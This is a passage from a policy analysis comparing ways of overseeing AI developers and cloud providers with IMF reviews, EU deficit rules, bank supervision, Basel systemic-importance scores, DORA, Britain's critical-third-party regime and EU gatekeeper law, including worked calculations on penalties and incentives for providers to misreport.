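The Commission sued, and in July 2004, in *Commission v Council* (C-27/04), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the conclusions because the Council could not replace the legal procedure with its own, or change its earlier demands without a new proposal from the Commission. But the Court refused to treat the failed vote as a decision it could annul. The ministers therefore had to follow the procedure if they acted, but nobody could make them vote for the next step. That December the Commission decided that no further action was needed for the time being, and neither country paid a fine.

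The EU first loosened the rules in 2005, giving countries more time to correct a deficit and letting the Commission consider more mitigating factors. After the euro crisis began, a 2011 reform reversed the vote on penalties for euro countries, so that a penalty the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it. If a similar rule had applied in 2003, with the same votes and a two-thirds threshold, Germany's defenders would have needed 40 votes instead of 21 to block the Commission's recommendation.

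The 2011 reform made it harder for ministers to protect one another, but it also gave governments more reason to lobby the Commission. In 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, then cancelled their fines on the Commission's recommendation. The same year the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained its leniency towards France by saying "because it is France". By 2024, when the EU replaced many of the annual targets with multi-year spending plans, it had still never fined a country for an excessive deficit.

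### Applying the models to AI

If AI developers are like countries that borrow from the IMF, the companies that finance them are like the IMF's creditor members, and a government safety institute is like the IMF itself.

| In the Fund | In AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing country | A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI | A government can order a company to act |
| Creditor member | A provider such as Nvidia or Amazon | The provider finances the developer directly and sells to it as well |
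| The Fund | A safety institute such as Britain's | The institute has no loans to withhold |
| Executive Board | None yet | A board of AI companies would read its rivals' secrets |
| Article IV report | A regular published safety review | There are no agreed measures of safety |

The IMF's Article IV reviews are more relevant to infrastructure providers than its loan conditions are, because creditor countries undergo the reviews too. Under a version of loan conditions, Nvidia could release money to OpenAI only after a safety institute had approved OpenAI's precautions, but only the developer would be under review. An institute with a mandate similar to Article IV would examine how Amazon screens its customers and secures its servers as well as how it tests its Nova models. It would also visit Oracle and CoreWeave, which current AI laws barely affect.

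The data grades would also be worth copying. A published D for missing information might have warned agencies about Microsoft's government cloud, GCC High, before so many depended on it. Recording what happened to earlier advice, as the Fund does, would help outsiders see which problems a company had not addressed. The consent rule would not be worth copying, because companies with the worst reports would have the most reason to refuse publication. A body reviewing AI suppliers could publish every report and remove only the details that would help a thief.

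The Fund's voting system would work badly for AI oversight. Suppose a review body gave cloud companies votes in proportion to their revenue and required 85% for major decisions. With market shares of 26%, 19% and 16%, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each have a veto. At 70%, none of them could block a decision alone, but any two could. At 50%, the three could pass anything they agreed on. No threshold would make such a body independent of the companies it reviewed. The EU's experience is also a warning about peer review among companies, such as the signatories of the White House accord, because each has a reason to excuse conduct it may later want excused in its own case.

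The Fund relies on persuasion partly because no government stands above its members, but the United States can require Nvidia to hand over documents, fine it or stop its exports. If Congress gave a safety institute only the Fund's powers, it would be choosing a weak form of oversight that the Fund has to accept. An AI reviewer also should not adopt the Fund's rule that a member may harm others as long as it keeps itself stable. If someone steals a model from a badly guarded data centre, most of the victims may have no connection with the company that owns the building.

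The lack of agreed measures is harder to fix. Economists broadly agree on how to calculate a deficit, even when they disagree about policy. In AI, the closest thing to a common measure is training compute, which doesn't measure how well a company protects its models. Nvidia's risk scores can't be compared with Amazon's thresholds. Even agreed measures need checking. In 2009 Greece raised its estimate of that year's deficit from under 4% of GDP to more than 12%, and the EU then gave its statistics office stronger powers to check national figures. Agreement on the figures doesn't guarantee enforcement either. France and Germany escaped penalties in 2003 although nobody disputed that they were over the deficit limit.

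Trade secrets limit what a review can share. The Fund's archives are immune from legal demands, and its staff may not publish confidential information without the consent of whoever supplied it. But staff can't withhold information that the Board's directors need to do their job. If Google and Amazon had seats on an AI board, the same rule would entitle them to read about each other's weaknesses and Anthropic's. A board of officials and independent experts would mostly avoid this problem.

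An annual review would also be slow. After the talks end, the Fund's Board may not meet for two months, and by then a developer could have replaced the model under discussion. Anthropic's Risk Reports appear more often than once a year. The delay matters less for infrastructure providers, because buildings, staff checks and procedures for screening customers change more slowly than models. An Article IV review would therefore suit CoreWeave better than OpenAI, though a reviewer would still need to investigate serious incidents as they happened.

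### Proposals modelled on the Fund and its relatives

Some proposals invoke the IMF but borrow little from how it works. In *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI*, Gundani (2025) suggests that the world may need a "Bretton Woods for algorithms", after the 1944 conference that created the Fund. She describes common standards, trusted exchange of data, and independent review in general terms, but no body that would inspect companies. She also reports a proposal from Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, for a scientific panel on AI safety like the one that assesses climate research. The United Nations has been setting up a panel of this kind, which could warn governments that data centres were badly protected but would not inspect them.

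The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators. The board has no legal power over its members, but they agree to let one another review them. It inspired a 2023 proposal in *Foreign Affairs* by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who later joined Microsoft to run its AI division. They suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board to deal with dangerous disruptions from AI. They wanted oversight to cover the whole supply chain, from chip production to the final user, which would include Nvidia and the cloud companies. They also wanted technology companies to take part in governing AI, which could give those companies a say in how strict the oversight was.

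Another 2023 proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each government's rules for civilian AI met a common standard, and members could refuse to trade in AI products or chips with countries that failed. Infrastructure providers would come under review only if the standard required governments to supervise them. The approach resembles how the Fund judges a country's bank regulators in its financial assessments, and it avoids treating a company like a sovereign state.

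The IMF could already examine some of this itself. Under its 2022 guidance, staff must examine any issue that significantly affects a country's economic stability, and Nvidia's guarantees might qualify. But where the IMF lacks expertise, its staff are expected only to analyse the problem, not to recommend a policy. They could warn the United States about circular financing, but they would be poorly placed to judge whether an Amazon technician could copy Claude. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which Gundani describes, measures how ready countries are to benefit from AI and does not cover safety.

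Any international reviewer would also have to deal with the United States as its dominant member, since Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave are all American. The United States could refuse to join, or join and delay its own review, as it did with the assessment of its financial system. A country that rents computing from these companies would have some leverage if it made access to its market depend on the review. But it would first have to consider what its hospitals and ministries would use if Microsoft or Amazon left.

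## Bank supervision, critical-supplier rules and gatekeeper law as models

Governments find it hard to close large banks, and would struggle to do without Microsoft or Amazon, because too many people depend on them. Bank regulators therefore examine the most important banks more closely than the rest. European and British regulators have begun to treat cloud companies similarly, because banks use them or because the companies might shut out competitors.

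| Regime | Who is covered | What the supervisor can see | What it can order | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening by banks | Every bank | Customer files, monitoring software, internal audits | Fines, an outside monitor, a limit on growth | Whether a law-abiding customer's work is dangerous |
| Systemically important banks | Banks above a cutoff score, or chosen by judgement | Nearly all of a bank's books | More capital, a plan for failure | Smaller banks that turn out to matter |
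| EU critical suppliers | Technology suppliers that many financial firms could not easily replace | Documents, systems and premises used for finance | Recommendations, and fines for obstruction | Work for customers outside finance |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability | The same, plus reports by outside experts | Binding directions, conditions and bans | Work for customers outside finance |
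| EU gatekeepers | Platforms that businesses need to reach their users | Documents, data and algorithms | Fair treatment of customers and rivals, backed by fines | Whether an AI model is dangerous |

### Banks that screen their customers

American anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to verify who its customers are, watch their transactions for signs of crime, and report suspicious ones to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. The bank must also have someone independent test these arrangements. Examiners from its regulator read a sample of customer files and check which transactions the monitoring software covers. Prosecutors can charge a bank that screens badly, even if it never intended to help a criminal.

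In October 2024 the American arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its anti-money-laundering programme and to conspiring to launder money. It agreed to pay about $3.09 billion to the Justice Department and three regulators. According to the Justice Department, the bank's software did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and one of the networks gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. Executives had held down spending on the programme under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm".

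The penalties average about $490 million a year over those six and a quarter years. TD expected to spend about $500 million on repairs in its 2025 financial year. If proper monitoring had cost about that much every year, a bank with a fair chance of not being caught would have saved money by neglecting it. Routine monitoring probably costs less than repairs, but the comparison suggests that even a record fine may not deter a company that doubts it will be caught.

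The regulator of national banks also barred TD's American banks from growing beyond their existing assets of about $434 billion. The cap hurt TD's shareholders without closing any customer's account. The Federal Reserve put a similar limit on Wells Fargo in 2018, after a scandal over fake accounts, and kept it for seven years.

A limit on growth would work well as a way to regulate cloud companies. FedRAMP could have used one to stop new agencies from joining Microsoft's GCC High while letting those already on it continue without disruption. An AI regulator could similarly bar a cloud company from opening new data centres for frontier training until it had fixed its security problems. Some of the harm would fall on developers that had been counting on the new capacity.

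The TD case also shows how slowly examiners can work. Regulators fined the bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions in a Florida fraud. The gaps in its software then lasted six years, although examiners and the bank's own auditors had raised concerns about the programme.

### Applying customer screening to cloud companies

| | Bank | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Crimes that the law defines | Careless or dangerous AI work, much of it legal |
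| What it sees | The payments themselves | Machines, hours and traffic, rarely the customer's code |
| Where it reports | FinCEN | No equivalent body for AI |
| Who examines its screening | Bank regulators | Nobody routinely |
| Whether it can own its customers | American law sets strict limits | Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic |

A bank that moves criminal money has the evidence in its own records, but a cloud company can't see a developer's safety tests. An examiner could fairly penalise the cloud company for failing to find out who owned a customer, but it would be much harder to justify a penalty for not noticing that the customer had skipped a test for biological weapons risks.

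Fines also lead banks to report too much. A bank risks punishment if it overlooks a money launderer but faces almost no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. When the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018, those that kept track said investigators had followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The group wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share they use is probably higher.

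To avoid fines, some banks close the accounts of customers who look risky, such as charities working in war zones. A cloud company facing similar fines might turn away researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, because their work would look suspicious. But a regulator that required vetting only for customers with frontier-scale clusters would have only dozens of cases to review, and could ask about each one.

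Bank law also addresses a conflict of interest that AI rules do not cover, which arises when a company owns part of a customer it screens. American banking groups generally may not own more than 5% of the voting shares of an ordinary company, though there are exceptions. If lawmakers copied this limit for cloud companies, it would hardly affect Amazon, because its shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Lawmakers would have to count non-voting shares as well, or require a cloud company that owns part of a customer to let someone else screen that customer.

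### How the Basel score works

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, created a score for finding the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. It compares each bank with a sample of the world's largest. For each indicator, such as total lending and other exposures, the calculation is:

Indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for the sample × 10,000

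The result is the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with €2 trillion of exposures in a sample that totals €100 trillion scores 200.

The indicators used to decide whether a bank is systemically important fall into five categories: size, connections with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services are to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. Each category counts for a fifth of the final score. Suppose a bank scores 200 for size and 150, 100, 120 and 180 for the others. Its average is 750 ÷ 5 = 150, which is above the cutoff of 130, so it counts as systemically important. National supervisors can also use their judgment to add a bank that scores below the cutoff.

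The November 2025 list had 29 banks. Each must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 1% of its risk-adjusted assets. Banks with higher scores must hold more. All of them must also plan for how the authorities could wind them down without a public rescue, and they face closer supervision.

The score used to list global systemically important banks estimates how much damage a bank's failure would cause. It doesn't measure how likely the bank is to fail, which is left to supervisors to assess, so a cautious bank and a reckless one can score the same. Credit Suisse was on the list and still needed a state-backed rescue in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the same month, was far too small for the list, but the panic spread to other banks and the US government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. The Federal Reserve's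 review found that the bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed. Examiners had noticed many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them in time.

### An illustrative score for AI computing

The simplest version of the Basel score for AI would use only market share. Amazon, with 26% of the cloud market, would score 2,600 points, Microsoft 1,900, Google 1,600, Oracle 400 and CoreWeave 200. All five would exceed the Basel cutoff of 130, which regulators chose for an industry with many more large firms. A cutoff of 1,000 would select only Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia would be left out because it mainly sells chips rather than cloud services.

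A fuller version could adapt the five Basel categories. The three companies below are fictional and their scores are invented.

| Category | What it measures | Large general cloud | AI specialist | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of AI computing rented out | 3,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Connections | Share of money invested in developers or guaranteed for them | 2,500 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Difficulty of replacement | Share of frontier training runs hosted | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
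| Custody, in place of complexity | Share of other companies' frontier models stored | 2,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Cross-border activity | Share of AI computing run abroad | 3,500 | 500 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **2,400** | **1,300** | **800** |

On market share alone, the specialist would score 200 points and be excluded. Because developers rely on it for training and keep their models on its machines, its average score is 1,300, which is high enough to include it. Oracle and CoreWeave might be included for the same reason.

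The chip maker, with 800 points, is still not covered. To include it, the regulator could split the size category equally between computing rented out and chips sold. If the company sold 80% of the chips, its size score would be (0 + 8,000) ÷ 2 = 4,000, and its average would double to 1,600. Whoever picks the indicators therefore largely decides which companies are covered, and the companies would lobby over that choice.

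A good list of indicators would still miss small hosts. Suppose a minor data-centre company stores one of the world's ten frontier models and does little else. It would score 1,000 for custody and close to zero for the rest, an average of about 200. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, and could take it from this company or from Amazon. An average share is a reasonable measure for banks because the damage from a bank's failure tends to grow with its size. For theft, a simpler and safer rule would be to inspect every company that holds a frontier model's weights, whatever its size.

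Scores based on shares would also stay the same if every provider halved its security staff or built ten times as many data centres. Some banks have also lowered their scores by shrinking their activities in December, because the calculation has relied on year-end figures. A cloud company could similarly schedule a training run between two reporting dates, so a regulator would need figures for the whole year.

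A regulator could use a score of this kind to decide how often to visit each company, but it would have to make the visits to find out how good the company's security is.

### The EU's critical suppliers to finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for outside technology services. Three EU financial authorities use the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. They consider how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, what they use it for and how hard it would be to replace, according to Libnanews' *Banks*.

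In November 2025, EU authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. The list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not Nvidia or CoreWeave. The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the authorities will examine whether these companies manage risk well enough to keep their services running.

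One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand documents, interview staff and inspect premises, and it assesses continuity, the physical security of data centres and the confidentiality of data. Anthropic needs to know the same things about the buildings that hold its model weights. If a European bank and an AI developer use the same building, an inspection on the bank's behalf may also protect the developer.

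But developers often train their largest models at purpose-built sites, such as the campus in Indiana where Amazon supplies computing to Anthropic. A European financial authority has no reason to visit such a site unless it also serves European financial firms. Even then, the authority can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the European authorities' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though some of the providers' EU subsidiaries are on the list.

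The sanctions are weaker than they look. The lead authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with €100 billion a year in turnover, the calculation is:

€100 billion ÷ 365 × 1% ≈ €2.7 million a day

Over six months that comes to about €500 million, or half a percent of a year's turnover. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models, 3% of turnover, is six times as high. The penalty also applies only when a supplier obstructs the authority, for example by withholding documents. If the authority finds a serious weakness and recommends a fix, the supplier can refuse and explain why. The authority can publicise the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This leaves it to the banks to act, and they may have no alternative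 supplier.

### How DORA treats AI

On 31 July 2026 the three authorities issued a joint statement on the risks that frontier models pose to financial firms' computer systems. They want firms to get better at preventing and detecting attacks. The statement creates no new legal duties for companies that supply AI or cloud services, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). But suppliers can expect harder questions from their customers, because DORA requires financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts, including rights to audit and inspect the supplier.

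For the most important services, the contract must also require the supplier to take part in threat-led penetration testing, in which hired experts imitate real attackers and try to break into live systems. Nothing else in current law is as close to a trial theft of model weights. But the testers choose targets that matter to a bank, so the test would normally exclude a server that holds a developer's unreleased model.

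Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* (2026). System failures accounted for about 51% of them and cybersecurity for about 10%. About 29%, or nearly 1,000, began with a failure at an outside supplier. Firms report only incidents that affect their own services or data, so the theft of an AI developer's model weights from a cloud company might not be counted.

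The European Central Bank is approaching the same problem from the banks' side. According to Libnanews, its priorities for 2027 to 2029 include reviewing how much banks depend on cloud companies and whether banks could restore critical functions if one of those companies failed.

DORA's register is the easiest part to adapt to AI. Developers could file a list of every data centre that holds their weights and the company that runs each one. A regulator would then know which buildings to inspect, including those of small hosts that a score based on market share would miss.

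### The UK's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime with stronger powers. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier can object before the Treasury decides.

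The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) advise the Treasury and then oversee the supplier together. Their method, described in the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), relies more on judgement than the Basel formula does. They look at how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, and whether trouble could spread through the services it supports. They may also consider whether firms could switch to another supplier in time and whether the supplier has direct access to the firms' assets.

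The Treasury announced its first designations of critical third parties in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). From 13 July 2026, the designations cover British or European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) contrasts these four with the 19 on the EU's list, although the British law can also apply to suppliers outside technology.

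Each year a designated company has to send the regulators an assessment of how well it has followed their rules. It also has to test its defences against severe scenarios and rehearse its response to a major incident with some of its customers. If the regulators aren't satisfied, they can demand documents, visit, or commission a report from an outside expert. They can choose this expert themselves or let the company do it. Kratos, which assessed GCC High, worked for the company it was assessing. If regulators always chose the expert, the expert would be under less pressure to please the company.

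To advance their objectives, the regulators can also order a company to do or stop doing almost anything, with immediate effect if necessary. Investigators can enter the company's premises with a court warrant. The power to give orders is an advantage over DORA, under which authorities can only make recommendations.

When a company breaks the rules, the regulators can criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services or forbid financial firms to use them. The law lists no fines. The Treasury can designate a company only if disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence, and the regulators may impose a ban or a condition only if doing so will not threaten either. A complete and immediate ban on Amazon would therefore almost certainly be unlawful. The regulators could more plausibly forbid new contracts, which would work like the limit on TD's growth.

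### What the continuity rules leave out

The Treasury's announcement limits oversight to the systemic services that these companies provide to the financial sector and excludes their wider operations. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that designation is not the same as authorisation. Amazon can't claim that the FCA has approved it, and the FCA won't test whether Amazon's Nova models could help someone make a weapon.

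The boundary of this oversight could shift as banks adopt AI. If most British banks came to use Claude to detect fraud and bought it through Amazon's Bedrock, regulators might decide that Bedrock was a systemic service and examine how Amazon runs it. They would check whether Claude stays available and whether the banks' data is secure, but it would still be outside their remit to assess whether the model can help a criminal attack someone other than a bank.

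In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury has chosen only established technology companies with large cloud businesses. The committee welcomed the designations but said the government may also need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

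Designating an AI developer as a critical supplier to protect continuity of service could make it harder to act on safety. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to obey a government order over security, but a regulator responsible for continuity would see the shutdown as an outage. A developer that must keep its service running for banks has more reason to hesitate before withdrawing a dangerous model. That obligation also discourages a cloud company from cutting the developer off.

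Continuity planning can also help safety. If every bank has a tested replacement for Claude, a government can order Anthropic to withdraw the model without disrupting payments. Continuity rules would therefore serve safety best if they made customers prepare to lose a supplier, as the European Central Bank's review may do, rather than only pressing the supplier to keep its service running.

### Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers

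The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates companies that control access to a market. It presumes that a platform is a "gatekeeper" if its owner is large enough and the platform has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years in a row. These thresholds suit consumer services such as Google's search engine but work poorly for cloud computing, where one customer may be a bank with millions of customers of its own.

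Neither Amazon Web Services nor Microsoft's Azure meets the numerical test for gatekeepers, but the law also lets the European Commission designate a platform on other evidence after an investigation. The Commission opened investigations into both in November 2025 and provisionally concluded on 25 June 2026 that both should be designated (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It cited their large, established customer base, the cost of switching away, and investment that seems to have outpaced competitors'.

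As part of its case, the Commission found that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that the two companies seemed to keep much of the new demand that AI creates. Amazon's ties to Anthropic and Microsoft's ties to OpenAI may therefore count as evidence that the cloud companies need closer supervision. The Commission was concerned with market power, but an AI safety regulator could use the same evidence to decide which companies to inspect.

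Bloomberg reported that the decision was due in November, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026). It had not come by 30 November, when Reuters reported that the Commission was set to designate both services within weeks. The report, carried in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*, cited two people with direct knowledge, who said the services would also face new conditions but declined to describe them. The companies would have six months to comply after a decision, so the duties would not apply before the middle of 2027.

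Amazon says competition in Europe is healthy and objects to overlapping regulations. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing power, and market-share figures give that complaint some support. Google had 14% of the world cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, according to Statista data quoted by CNA, and 16% in the third quarter, according to Synergy, though the two sources may not count in the same way. If the Commission designates only Amazon and Microsoft, Google will be the only one of the three largest cloud companies without the new duties, even though it has the strongest AI laboratory of its own.

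### What competition duties do for safety

Gatekeepers must let customers move their data and connect to other services, and they may not favour their own products unfairly. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. It has fined American companies three times, according to The Business Times: Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google a total of €890 million.

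Making it easier to switch providers would help anyone who wants to hold a provider to account, including an inspector. In the earlier illustration, the inspector had to approve a flawed service with an expected loss of $500 million because moving 20 agencies off it would have cost $2 billion. If portability rules cut that cost to $20 million per agency, moving all 20 would cost $400 million, less than the expected loss, and the inspector could refuse approval.

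Customers could also switch from a strict provider to a lax one, as the Israeli military unit that Microsoft cut off reportedly planned to do. The DMA would make such moves cheaper. Competition rules therefore work better for safety if all providers have to screen customers to the same standard.

The DMA also bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. If the Commission designates Amazon's cloud, this should prevent Amazon from studying Anthropic's confidential data on its servers to improve its own Nova models. The Commission could demand Amazon's internal documents to check. But the duty binds only the gatekeeper, so it is unlikely to deter a criminal who bribes a technician for access to the data.

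The ban on unfair self-preference could complicate a provider's review of other companies' models. Suppose Amazon refuses to sell a rival's model through Bedrock because it failed a safety test. The rival might complain that Amazon was protecting its own Nova models. To defend itself, Amazon would need written criteria and evidence that it applies them to Nova too. Microsoft gave no such criteria when it tested DeepSeek's R1, so a rule meant to keep competition fair might make these reviews more open. The rule might also lead a cautious company to list a model it would rather refuse.

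### Britain's decision on cloud market status

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for how it behaves, but it has not given any company that status for cloud services. To qualify, a company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026). It must also have a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain, a test that both Amazon and Microsoft would meet.

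An inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" for their cloud services. The CMA chose to negotiate first. On 16 October 2026 it reported that the two companies had begun connecting their data centres with Google's, had removed the fees they charged customers for taking data to a competitor, and had introduced AI tools that automate parts of a move. It still sees barriers to switching and is keeping a formal investigation under review, with another update due in spring 2027.

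The CMA proposed to designate Microsoft for its business software, including Windows, Office and the Copilot assistant, and has to decide by February 2027. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who, on the same day, welcomed the CMA's "acknowledgement" that the company's position in cloud does not justify designation. The CMA had announced no such conclusion.

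Negotiation brought changes without a long legal dispute, but the companies knew that the CMA could open an investigation if they stopped making them. An AI safety institute that relied on persuasion would do better with a similar power in reserve.

One item on the CMA's list directly affects security. The CMA has agreed with both companies to improve how identity and access management systems, which control who can log in and what they can open, work across different clouds. A developer that keeps its weights with several providers could then apply one set of rules everywhere and notice more quickly if someone had too much access. But if several clouds come to trust the same sign-in system, a stolen key could open all of them. In 2023, hackers read American officials' email because one stolen Microsoft key worked on accounts it was never meant for. Preventing such a breach across clouds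 is a task for security engineers rather than a competition regulator.

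## Proposals for overseeing infrastructure providers, and the case against them

Banking and competition law apply to cloud companies, but only for purposes other than AI safety. Heim and colleagues argue for AI-specific supervision. They want cloud companies to screen developers on the government's behalf, and they argue that a company doing this screening needs to be inspected itself.

### Why a provider might file a false report

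A regulator that relies on a cloud company's reports is relying on a business with its own interests, which sets prices, picks its customers and treats some better than others. If that company also owns or finances the AI developer it supplies, both profit from rapid progress in AI, and both lose money if a report halts a training run. Heim and colleagues conclude that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" and need extra outside scrutiny. At Google, which trains Gemini in its own data centres, the same managers could end up writing the report and bearing the financial loss.

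The argument assumes that cloud companies file reports they could falsify. They have had no general duty to tell the US government about large training runs since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so for now the danger is that they don't report them at all. That danger would grow if a new law made the companies the government's main source of information.

A hypothetical example shows how much a stake in the developer matters. A provider finds that a developer has broken a safety rule. Reporting it would cost the provider $500 million in orders and cut the developer's value by 5%. If the provider owns $150 billion of the developer's shares, a little less than Amazon's stake in Anthropic at the offer price, it would lose another $7.5 billion. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it would suffer the same losses and pay a penalty.

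| Provider | Cost of reporting | Penalty needed if the chance of discovery is 10% | Penalty needed if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the developer | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $150 billion stake | $8 billion | $72 billion | $8 billion |

If the chance of discovery is 10%, a provider saves money on average by staying silent unless the penalty is more than nine times the cost of reporting. A penalty the size of TD Bank's, $3.09 billion, would deter neither provider. If the chance is 50%, a penalty equal to the cost of reporting is enough, so inspections that make discovery more likely may achieve more than higher fines. The example leaves out the possibility that silence might lead to an accident, and that executives might fear prison more than a fine that shareholders pay.

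### Reputation, liability and rivals

Nvidia's trouble over smuggled chips is a recent test of whether concern for reputation makes a supplier check its customers honestly. Lawmakers proposed mandatory location checks in May 2025. Nvidia was still calling the known diversion of chips negligible in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It announced stricter checks on 30 November, the day before Huang first testified.

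By then Huang had resigned, on 12 November, after reports of affairs that included one with Alice Huang, and the board had reinstated him 11 days later. Trump, who had lobbied for his return, told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once the share price started falling, WXXI News reported. Huang denies that the president pressured them. Embarrassment did bring reforms, but late, and investors seem to have worried more about losing Huang than about the company's export checks.

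The prospect of legal liability affected how Nvidia dealt with chip buyers even though the Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on renting chips from abroad. Nvidia warned buyers that the bill could expose them and Nvidia to legal action, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. It also indicated that it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

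That limit is loose enough that a cloud company with 100,000 chips could still rent 50,000 of them to a Chinese developer, enough in the earlier example to pass 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November on remote access may now prevent this. But a cloud company faces no comparable liability for overlooking a developer's missing safety test, because no law makes it responsible for checking.

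Rival providers would gain from exposing one another's lapses, but they can't see inside one another's data centres. They may also share a reason to stay silent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, so any of them that reported Anthropic would hurt its own investment.

In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned officials about the security of Anthropic's models. If so, this is the best evidence against the false-reporting argument, because Amazon spoke up despite its very large stake in Anthropic. But Amazon also sells competing models, and because it had no duty to report, it could choose what to tell officials and when.

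### The remedies

| Remedy | Who would run it | What they need to know | Which practices it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for large data centres | A national regulator | Security plans, owners, largest customers | Data-centre security and customer checks; own models if the licence covers them |
| Spot checks and a chip registry | Government inspectors | Sales, transfers and locations of chips | Mainly customer checks |
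| Outside audit | Private auditors under a public overseer | Access logs, customer files, staff interviews | Data-centre security and customer checks; own models in a broad audit |
| Whistleblower protection | A regulator and the courts | What employees have seen | All three |
| Independence rules | A supervisor like those for banks | Stakes, guarantees, managers' pay | Customer checks and reviews of hosted models |
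| Structural separation | A competition authority or legislature | Ownership, contracts, market shares | Customer checks; own models would move to another company |

Heim and colleagues suggest licensing cloud companies as governments license operators of other critical infrastructure, an idea close to Microsoft's 2023 proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes enforcing a similar scheme through the supply of chips. Access to the newest chips could depend on companies notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and sharing safety test results. The threat of losing access is credible while chips are scarce, but enforcing it would require Nvidia to refuse customers that it also finances.

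Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online.

A regulator that licensed every sizeable data centre would waste most of its effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts hundreds or thousands of sites above 5 megawatts and notes that over 80% of data centres' power goes to work other than AI. A 5-megawatt site can power roughly 3,500 AI chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, they would take more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A higher threshold would exclude most of these sites, but the regulator would still need to cover a small site that stored a frontier model's weights.

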